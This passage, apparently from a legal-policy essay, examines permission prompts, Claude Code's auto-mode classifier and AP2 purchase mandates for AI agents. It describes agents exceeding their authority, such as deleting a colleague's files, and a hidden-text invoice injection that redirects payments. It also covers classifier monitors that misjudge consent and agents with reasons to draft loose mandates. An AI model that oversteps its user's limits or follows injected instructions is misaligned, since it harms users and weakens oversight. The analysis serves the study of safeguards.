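The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would make real users less careful than the testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that software would replace most prompts by default, and a low human catch rate supported that change. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands,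 so outsiders cannot judge how easy they were to recognize.

### Surveys and experiments by other researchers

Independent surveys support the claim that many users approve requests without reading them properly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer said in an interview that reading everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

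Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

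These are self-reports, and quick approval of a familiar command can be sensible. Two experiments measured catch rates, and participants in both did much better than Anthropic's testers.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Many of the misses were approvals of a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68%.

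Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

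| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Unwanted requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: coding session | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 20 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact details of the action | 20 | 50% | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues: details, user's original limits and full log | 20 | 50% | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: same facts, with the consequence stated | 20 | 50% | 75.8% |
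| Yan: plain-language description | 34 | 39% | 59.6% |

The difference in results between Hossain and colleagues' last two prompts could easily be chance, but the overall benefit of more information is fairly clear. However, approvals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fullest prompt.

These results don't refute Anthropic's. Participants in both experiments had no programming to finish, so they could give the requests their full attention. Bad requests were also common, and people look harder for something they keep finding. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, which is normal with a decent coding agent. Neither experiment tested whether people catch less after 50 prompts. Wu and colleagues list a decline over the session as a hypothesis for future research, so the fall from 17% to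 5% still needs an independent test.

In the experiments, better prompts helped people who were already paying attention, so inattention is not the only problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, so a user can approve it without knowing what it will do. Many permission prompts would fail the test that Judge Blatchford applied to the master's messages in *The Julia Blake*.

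Users may not notice when their review is inadequate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected results but still missed hidden defects. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found many.

Reading a good prompt also takes time. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the best prompt. Anthropic says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts. Although asking takes the agent no effort, answering 100 prompts carefully, at 33 seconds each, would take the user 55 minutes a day.

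### Whole plans and single steps

Claude Code users review plans much more carefully than individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal before editing anything, and the user decides whether it should go ahead. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests.

A plan is easier to judge than a command. It usually comes once per task rather than every few seconds, and it describes a result the user cares about in words the user can follow. It is also easy to change, because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

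But the two percentages measure different things. As Anthropic's *permission modes* explains, the option for refusing a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Many rejections are therefore requests for revision. Users who turn on plan mode have also often chosen to review their agent's work. The 39% shows that people read plans closely enough to want changes, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous steps, because Anthropic's vendor did not hide one in a plan to see who would find it.

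Some developers also approve plans without reading them closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the reading altogether. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to check the result. One said they later lost 30 minutes during deployment because of a section they had skipped. *Waypoint* also cites an earlier system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, well above the 61% that Claude Code's users accepted but far below 97%.

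An approved plan also does not guarantee what the agent will do. One of the ten practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out. A plan to "remove outdated records" may also not specify the command or the database it will run on.

Questions about plans and questions about single steps therefore serve different reasons for requiring an express grant. Asking about a plan is a good way to find out what the user wants. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. But when a mistake would be permanent, the user needs to see the particular act, since the danger may be in a detail the plan leaves out.

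Asking more than once per task but less than once per command can also be useful. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with agents on multi-step tasks. Confirming the work at intermediate points took 13.54% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

Asking less often is not enough to make users catch unwanted actions. Yan had another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. Every attempt to read private information was unwanted,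 so "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. Yan's experiment can't show why this group approved more. Perhaps having set rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

A more promising approach is to ask about the plan, then ask again before any act on a short list of serious ones. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act's form similarly separates general powers from gifts. Users seem ready to treat some requests differently, since 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A coding agent's list can't include every write, though, because editing files is most of its job. The list would have to cover narrower acts, such as permanently deleting data or sending it outside the company.

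With fewer harmless prompts, a larger share of the remaining ones would deserve a refusal, as in the experiments where people caught more. One way to remove harmless prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its commands can do little damage. Anthropic reported that this cut the number of prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. But some commands need access to the network or the rest of the computer, and a sandbox cannot contain their effects. Any of these commands that are not on the short list will run unchecked unless software checks them.

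## Claude Code's auto mode: handing approval to software

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving commands one by one before Anthropic offered software to approve them. Some had turned approval prompts off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some Bash commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules left few commands that needed approval. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of users had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed every program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with any rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

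These users removed the approval prompts without having anyone else approve actions for them. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, keeps the prompts but sends them to a second AI model. This is delegated approval, in which someone or something other than the principal answers approval prompts.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. Even in auto mode, a "deny" rule blocks a command and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. Narrow "allow" rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply. But auto mode suspends broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

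With a few exceptions, the agent can read files and edit those in the working folder without review. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a model that decides whether each action may run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. A quick first check allows actions that look safe, and a slower one reasons about the rest.

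When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic's configuration guide divides the classifier's rules into "hard denies" and "soft denies." A hard deny applies whatever the user says. The built-in one stops the agent from sending code or secrets to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A soft deny blocks an action unless the user has specifically described it. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic considers even "you can force-push" too vague because it does not name the branch.

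Soft denies are therefore express-grant rules that software enforces. They are stricter in one way than the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, because an approval in Claude Code normally covers one action, while initials beside "make a gift" under the Act can cover years of gifts. Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so compaction can erase them, much as Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction about email. Only a deny rule in the settings is sure to survive compaction.

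### What Anthropic measured

In the study where testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding these testers' review would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

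Those commands were clearly dangerous, so they were a fairly easy test for the classifier. In March, Anthropic had run a harder test, using 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

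Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

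These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often either mode leads to harm overall. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Something like this could happen if the system flags sessions for attempted dangerous commands, because auto mode would then produce many flagged sessions in which the classifier had prevented the harm. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode.

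Users had also chosen their mode, and Anthropic was advising careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so the manual sessions may have included more work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage. Auto-mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but that doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

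### From opt-in to default

At the March launch, auto mode was a research preview for customers on the Team plan, and developers had to turn it on themselves. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on Enterprise plans and those who reached Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change.

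That exception has since ended. By late November, auto mode was the built-in default on every plan and provider in recent versions of Claude Code, for people using it in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and in scripts that run it with nobody present. In those scripts, any command that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged for approval in advance. Users can switch modes with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

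Auto mode has also become the default outside programming. In October, Anthropic (2026) turned it on by default in Claude Science, and on October 22 the company announced the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Whose approval is it?

Anthropic's descriptions of the classifier suggest different answers about whether it replaces a human approver or adds a second check. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf", and its engineers called the classifier "a substitute for a human approver". The configuration guide calls it "a second gate that runs after the permissions system".

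*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks a coding agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say whose files. The agent selects some that belong to the user's colleague, and the permission-checking software allows the deletion. The question is whether the user authorized it.

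If turning on auto mode is a standing grant, the answer is yes, because the user agreed in advance to whatever the classifier allows. But the contents of such a grant are hard to state, and unlike the meaning of Munnings's general words in 1827, they can change from one day to the next. The built-in list of blocked actions has dozens of entries and changes between versions, and the classifier applies it somewhat inconsistently. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 unwanted actions three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

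The classifier could instead be a delegate that makes each decision for the user, as a deputy might approve purchases while the owner is away. The deletion would then be authorized but mistaken. Agency law allows this if the user chose the delegate, because the express-grant requirement restricts agents who want to pass on their authority. But a human deputy who approves carelessly may have to pay for the damage. Software cannot, so the user can't recover the loss from the classifier. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, accepts this: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*.

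On the remaining reading, the classifier is a safety check that authorizes nothing. The agent's authority has to come from the user's request, which didn't cover a colleague's files, so the deletion was unauthorized whatever the classifier decided. Similarly, a bank clerk who accepts a power of attorney adds no powers to it. A brokerage supervisor must approve every order in a discretionary account, but the broker's authority comes from the client's signature.

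This reading fits the design best because, for a soft-blocked action, the classifier checks the user's own words for permission, which would be unnecessary if it could grant permission itself. The reading also protects users, because an agent cannot justify an action by the fact that nothing blocked it.

In Manual mode, nearly every command needed its own express permission. In auto mode, most commands run on implied authority, so the agent may do what the task reasonably requires. It needs specific words of permission only for a list of serious acts. Claude Code has thus moved from a rule much stricter than private law ever imposed to one close to the modern power of attorney.

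### A default as an express choice

The developer Jeroen Vonk turned on auto mode before it became the default and knew what it did, so "if it went wrong that was on me". Vonk argued in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the new default is different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Ganglani complained in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) that the change may have weakened teams' oversight "without anyone signing off on it".

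Some users expressly chose auto mode. On most individual and team plans, users who had set a different default get one prompt asking whether they want to switch, and they keep their setting if they decline. Approval prompts for Bash commands can also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Selecting it is an express choice, though someone who does so after many prompts may mainly want the prompts to stop.

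Users who had not chosen a setting see one notice, with a link, at the start of a session already in auto mode. Private law sometimes treats silence as consent, but on stricter terms. A brokerage firm, for example, must make detailed disclosures and wait 30 days before it may move clients who don't respond into a new fund. By that standard, ignoring the notice is not an express choice to delegate. A user who then watches the agent work without prompts for a month has probably consented, but only by implication. In a company, the employer may be the principal whose choice counts. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made a deliberate decision when it set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees, even if few of the employees thought about it.

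Manual mode needs no consent because it leaves the decision with the user, so it is a weak defense of the new default to say that software has to start in some mode and that nobody chose Manual mode either. A better defense is that auto mode reduces many agents' authority. Nearly half of command-line users had rules that allowed practically anything, and auto mode suspends those rules. But users who had carefully read every prompt lose protection, and in March Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them.

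### Knowing what is dangerous and what is allowed

The case for delegated approval is that it improves detection and reduces the number of questions. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. A user who sees few prompts also has time to read each one.

People may still approve unwanted actions that a model passes to them for review. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, a third group of 44 people had a model review the actions first. The model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than the group that had to decide on every action. Perfect detection did not help because participants still made the final decision. Claude Code depends less on the user's judgment because a block stands unless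 the user acts to lift it.

The main weakness of software approval is that it recognizes danger better than permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

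Yang and colleagues tested this weakness by giving 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The requests left some limits unstated, such as whose files or which part of the system the agent could touch. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that broke a limit and blocked 19 of the 52 that were allowed. With numbers that small, it may have done no better than chance at telling the two kinds of action apart. The other two products approved 80% and 93% of the actions that broke a limit.

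This is partly because the classifiers lacked information. Of the 143 such actions across the three products, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool results. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Unwanted actions | Missed | Allowed actions blocked |
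|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Anthropic: real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Yang and colleagues: limits unstated, third judgment | 24 | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues: same actions, limits stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error at once, which a more cautious or more lenient classifier could not have done. But some software let an action through even after recognizing that the user had not authorized it. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An express-grant rule exists to prevent a reviewer from accepting low risk in place of authorization.

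Another objection is that Claude Code's classifier is normally another Claude model, so the agent and its reviewer may misread a request in the same way. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the main problem. No vendor's model can apply a limit that nobody has stated, and the nine reviewer models they tested under a common procedure, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had miss rates of 29% to 87% with the original requests.

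The vendor's interests are a more serious concern, because Anthropic writes the default rules, ran or commissioned most of the tests that justify them, and sells a product that is more attractive when it interrupts less. Brokerage firms also supervise their own brokers, but FINRA can inspect the firms and expel them. A company that wants a separate reviewer can build one. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote a program that sent each pending action to a small model. The program approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

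Even enthusiastic users in effect require express approval for some actions. Zhou reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Kunsman turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes.

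Such a list would not have saved the colleague's experiment files, because deleting files was the task. Asking whose files to delete would have saved them, but Anthropic says auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating the limits at the start worked better than any reviewer. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with an extra sentence stating the limits, none of them proposed an action outside those limits, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, the researchers had written those sentences from the answer key, so no limit was missing, whereas a real user would have to think of every limit before the agent began.

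## Purchase mandates: authority signed before the agent shops

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in September 2025, is also based on stating an agent's limits before it starts. An agent can pay only if it presents a mandate, which is a signed statement of what its user has allowed. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among AP2's principles, which in legal terms means express rather than implied authority.

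The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol had an "Intent Mandate" for the user's request and a "Cart Mandate" for the final purchase, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. The current version uses different names. It is version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026. The agent shows the seller a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy and from whom. A Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card.

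Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate approves one finished basket at one price. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may put together a basket later, so it is a standing grant, though often a very small one.

### Two ways to buy concert tickets

One of AP2's own examples is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Suppose first that the tickets are already on sale and the user is at the keyboard. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out roughly these steps:

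1. The agent finds two floor seats for $940, and the seller signs the basket to confirm the offer.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls.
3. The user reads the details there and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
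5. The agent gives the seller the token and the Checkout Mandate. The seller checks that the basket still matches and takes the payment.

No language model may run the screen in steps 2 and 3. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hiding instructions in the text an agent reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

Now suppose the tickets go on sale on Friday morning, when the user will be on a flight. The agent must first tell the user what it thinks they want to buy. It then drafts open mandates, which the user approves on the same kind of screen. On Friday the agent fills a basket and signs the closed mandates with its own cryptographic key. It presents both sets of mandates so that the seller can check the items and the wallet can check the price.

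AP2's standard limit on items works by product code, so the agent has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of codes. Suppose the seller has published codes for its seating sections, and the user signs for two tickets in floor section A for at most $1,000 in total.

| What the agent finds on Friday | Result |
|---|---|
| Two seats in section A for $940 | The agent may buy them |
| Two seats in section A for $940, plus $90 in fees | The wallet must refuse, because the total is over the cap |
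| Two balcony seats for $600 | The seller must refuse, because the code is not on the list |
| One seat in section A for $470 | The seller must refuse, because the quantity is wrong |
| Two balcony seats for $600, if the user had signed only a price cap | The agent may buy them |

After a refusal, the agent may look for other tickets within the limits or ask the user to approve the $1,030 basket directly. It may not spend the extra $30 on the assumption that the user wouldn't mind, even if the user wrote last week that this band was worth $1,200. That message is like the amusement-park tickets on the babysitter's counter, and it carries no weight under AP2. Users can therefore miss out on something they wanted, especially if the seats sell out before the flight lands.

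The seller can also bring the user back into the purchase. If a mandate contains a limit that the seller's software doesn't recognize, such as "near the stage", the software must treat the limit as unmet. It can then return an error requesting the user's approval of the final basket.

### Proof for the seller and the bank

Suppose the agent had asked in the chat whether $940 for two floor seats was all right, and the user had said yes. The purchase would have been authorized, but the seller would have no evidence of the user's approval. If the user later disputed the charge, the seller could show a genuine account, a valid card and delivered tickets. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that this standard defense may not rebut a claim that a genuine agent went beyond its instructions.

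PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that banks, too, may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Troy Mann of the financial technology company FIS thinks banks will need to know who gave the agent permission to spend and whether they can prove it, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026).

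A signed mandate gives both of them something to check before the purchase and to produce in a dispute. It may also change the legal position. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal is bound if their own words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A mandate gives the seller a statement that the user approved. FBT Gibbons notes that a seller without one may have to rely on signals from the agent's platform. If the user asked for seats near the stage but signed only a price cap, a seller of balcony tickets would have a good argument for keeping the money, and the user would have to complain to the company behind the agent.

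This reason for express grants still applies when the user is easy to ask, and AP2 turns the user's answer into a signed document even when the user replies within seconds. But a seller that hears directly from the buyer doesn't need proof from the agent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* notes that when a user approves the final basket, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates.

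Mandates can also reveal less than a paper power of attorney, which shows every reader its full contents. The price cap is in the Payment Mandate, which the agent does not have to show to a seller that uses a separate payment processor, so the seller need not learn that this buyer would have paid $1,000.

The strength of the proof depends on who signs. In one version of AP2, the user approves the mandate with a digital credential from an outside issuer that the seller trusts. In another, the company that provides the agent shows the user its own screen, then signs with its own key. If there is a dispute, the seller then has to trust a company whose agent may have caused it.

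Even a perfect signature proves only what the user approved. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that it can't show that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives. In Wagman's example, an agent plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. Every payment is authorized and every seller delivers, but the agent has booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

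### Grants that cost almost nothing to write

AI has made express grants of authority easy to write, as well as making it easy to ask the user. Thomas Newbold could hardly have drafted a separate document for each payment his agents would make while he was in England, but an AI agent can do nearly that. Express grants can now cover purchases so small that nobody would have paid a lawyer to draft a power of attorney for them. For example, one sample pair of mandates in AP2's documentation allows an agent to buy a single pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour.

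This weakens an old objection to express-grant rules, that principals cannot be expected to list everything in advance. The agent can write the list, and the user only has to read it. Reading the draft may also expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends any money. A user who sees "section A or upper balcony" will probably notice that the agent has misread "close".

Because mandates are easy to draft, it is also practical to limit the total. Bertha Hecht's approvals of single trades set no such limit. An AP2 mandate for repeated purchases can include a budget for all of them and a maximum number of purchases. For example, a user could allow an agent to buy groceries once a week for up to $150 each time and $500 in total.

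An agent drafting a mandate can leave out a limit that matters. Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests rarely asked about missing limits, and an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions probably won't fill it in the mandate. The agent also has a reason to draft loosely, since a broad mandate makes its task easier to finish.

Courts may also have less reason to infer that the user withheld a power because such a document omits it, since software wrote the document in a second and the user approved it with a fingerprint. If the list omits floor section B, the user may never have thought about that section.

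### Broad mandates, signed unread

AP2's limits are optional, so a user can validly sign an open mandate that names no seller or items. A mandate for repeated purchases can cap each payment without capping the total. Users will be tempted to sign broad mandates because every refusal interrupts the shopping. Many Claude Code users have already written overbroad rules to avoid interruptions.

A mandate, like an agent's plan, comes once per task, so people might read it more carefully than they read permission prompts. But they already pay for coffee with a fingerprint, and they may use it just as automatically to sign a $5,000 mandate.

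According to the documentation, the limits keep the worst possible loss from a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". How much protection this gives depends on how tight the limits are. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from a British security think tank, describes a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. A mandate that set only the £1,000 limit would have authorized that payment, but one that allowed payments only to existing suppliers at verified bank details would not.

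More detailed mandates would help. Wagman proposes that they record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user accepts, and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Such a mandate would give the agent express authority but require it to ask about a few named matters.

No mandate will settle everything, though. FBT Gibbons describes a user who tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent has stayed within its spending limit and followed its rule on substitutes, but the user may still say that nobody authorized the purchase. A longer mandate could cover each of these points, but fewer people would read it.

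### Adoption and the law in 2026

Sixty organizations endorsed AP2 when it launched, according to Eco, but that does not mean they use it. Its development has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. AP2's sample agents work with simulated payment companies, and its documentation still places truly autonomous purchases "in the near future". Mandates are also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping through AI. Under UCP's specification, they take effect only if both the seller and the platform support them.

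Companies that handle money have mostly kept a person in charge of each payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". Banks are more cautious. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, and that JPMorgan Chase has said it will block them too. Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

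Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance and need not approve each transaction. RUSI's article argues that the rules are unclear about how much that consent covers when an agent chooses the payments. The business with the fake invoice might fail to recover its money as an unauthorized payment, because it had told the agent to pay invoices. It might also fail under the separate rules for fraud victims, which cover cases where a fraudster deceives a person but have no provision for cases where the fraudster deceives software.

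Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that, in the United States, software can form contracts for its user under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The open question is whether a particular purchase fell within what the user allowed, and who pays if it didn't. Federal banking agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In December, California was examining whether major banks unfairly make customers bear the losses when customers let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

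At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a strong reason to make agents respect limits. But if the signed mandate were the only evidence of those instructions, providers would also have a reason to make their agents draft broad mandates, which are harder to exceed. Courts could reduce that incentive by also considering what the user asked for in the chat.

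## A calculation: act, hold back or ask

When no mandate or instruction settles whether an AI agent should take an action, the agent can take it, hold back or ask its user. A short calculation shows when each choice is best and how much that depends on the burden of asking.

### LookOut's two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes how LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program, chose whether to act, hold back or ask. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to make an appointment or look at the calendar. At a low probability it did nothing, at a middling one it asked the user, and at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in what it could.

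Horvitz found the two thresholds by giving a value to each outcome, such as the annoyance of an unwanted calendar window, and picking the option with the highest average value. Users could change those values or set the thresholds themselves. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while and did nothing.

Horvitz accounted for the annoyance of a needless question, but his equations have no separate term for a user who gives the wrong answer. This hardly matters for a calendar, because a user who carelessly says yes can close the window that opens. Carelessly approving a payment or a deletion can do much more damage.

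### Adding a fallible user

Let *p* be the chance that the act is unwanted, *G* the gain if it is wanted and *L* the loss if it is not. Let *c* be the loss from asking and *r* the chance that the user, when asked, refuses an unwanted act (the catch rate). For now, assume that the user never refuses a wanted act.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* |
| Hold back | 0 |
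| Ask | (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* − *c* |

A wanted act goes ahead whether the agent asks or not, so *G* drops out when one subtracts the first line from the last:

advantage of asking over acting = *p* × *r* × *L* − *c*

As *c* approaches zero, asking is better than acting whenever *p* × *r* is above zero, which means whenever the act might be unwanted and the user might catch it.

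Holding back is harder to beat. Asking is better only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *c*. Even if *c* is zero, whether asking is better depends on *r*, because every unwanted act that the user fails to catch does its full damage.

### Deleting files to save $10

Suppose an agent could delete old files from a company's server and save $10 in storage fees. There is a 2% chance that somebody still needs the files, and replacing them would cost $1,000. Answering a question takes about five seconds of the user's time, worth $0.05.

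| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Act | −$10.20 |
| Hold back | $0.00 |
| Ask a user who catches every unwanted act | $9.75 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 89% | $7.55 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% | −$7.53 |
| Act after an express grant has cut *p* to 0.2% | $7.98 |

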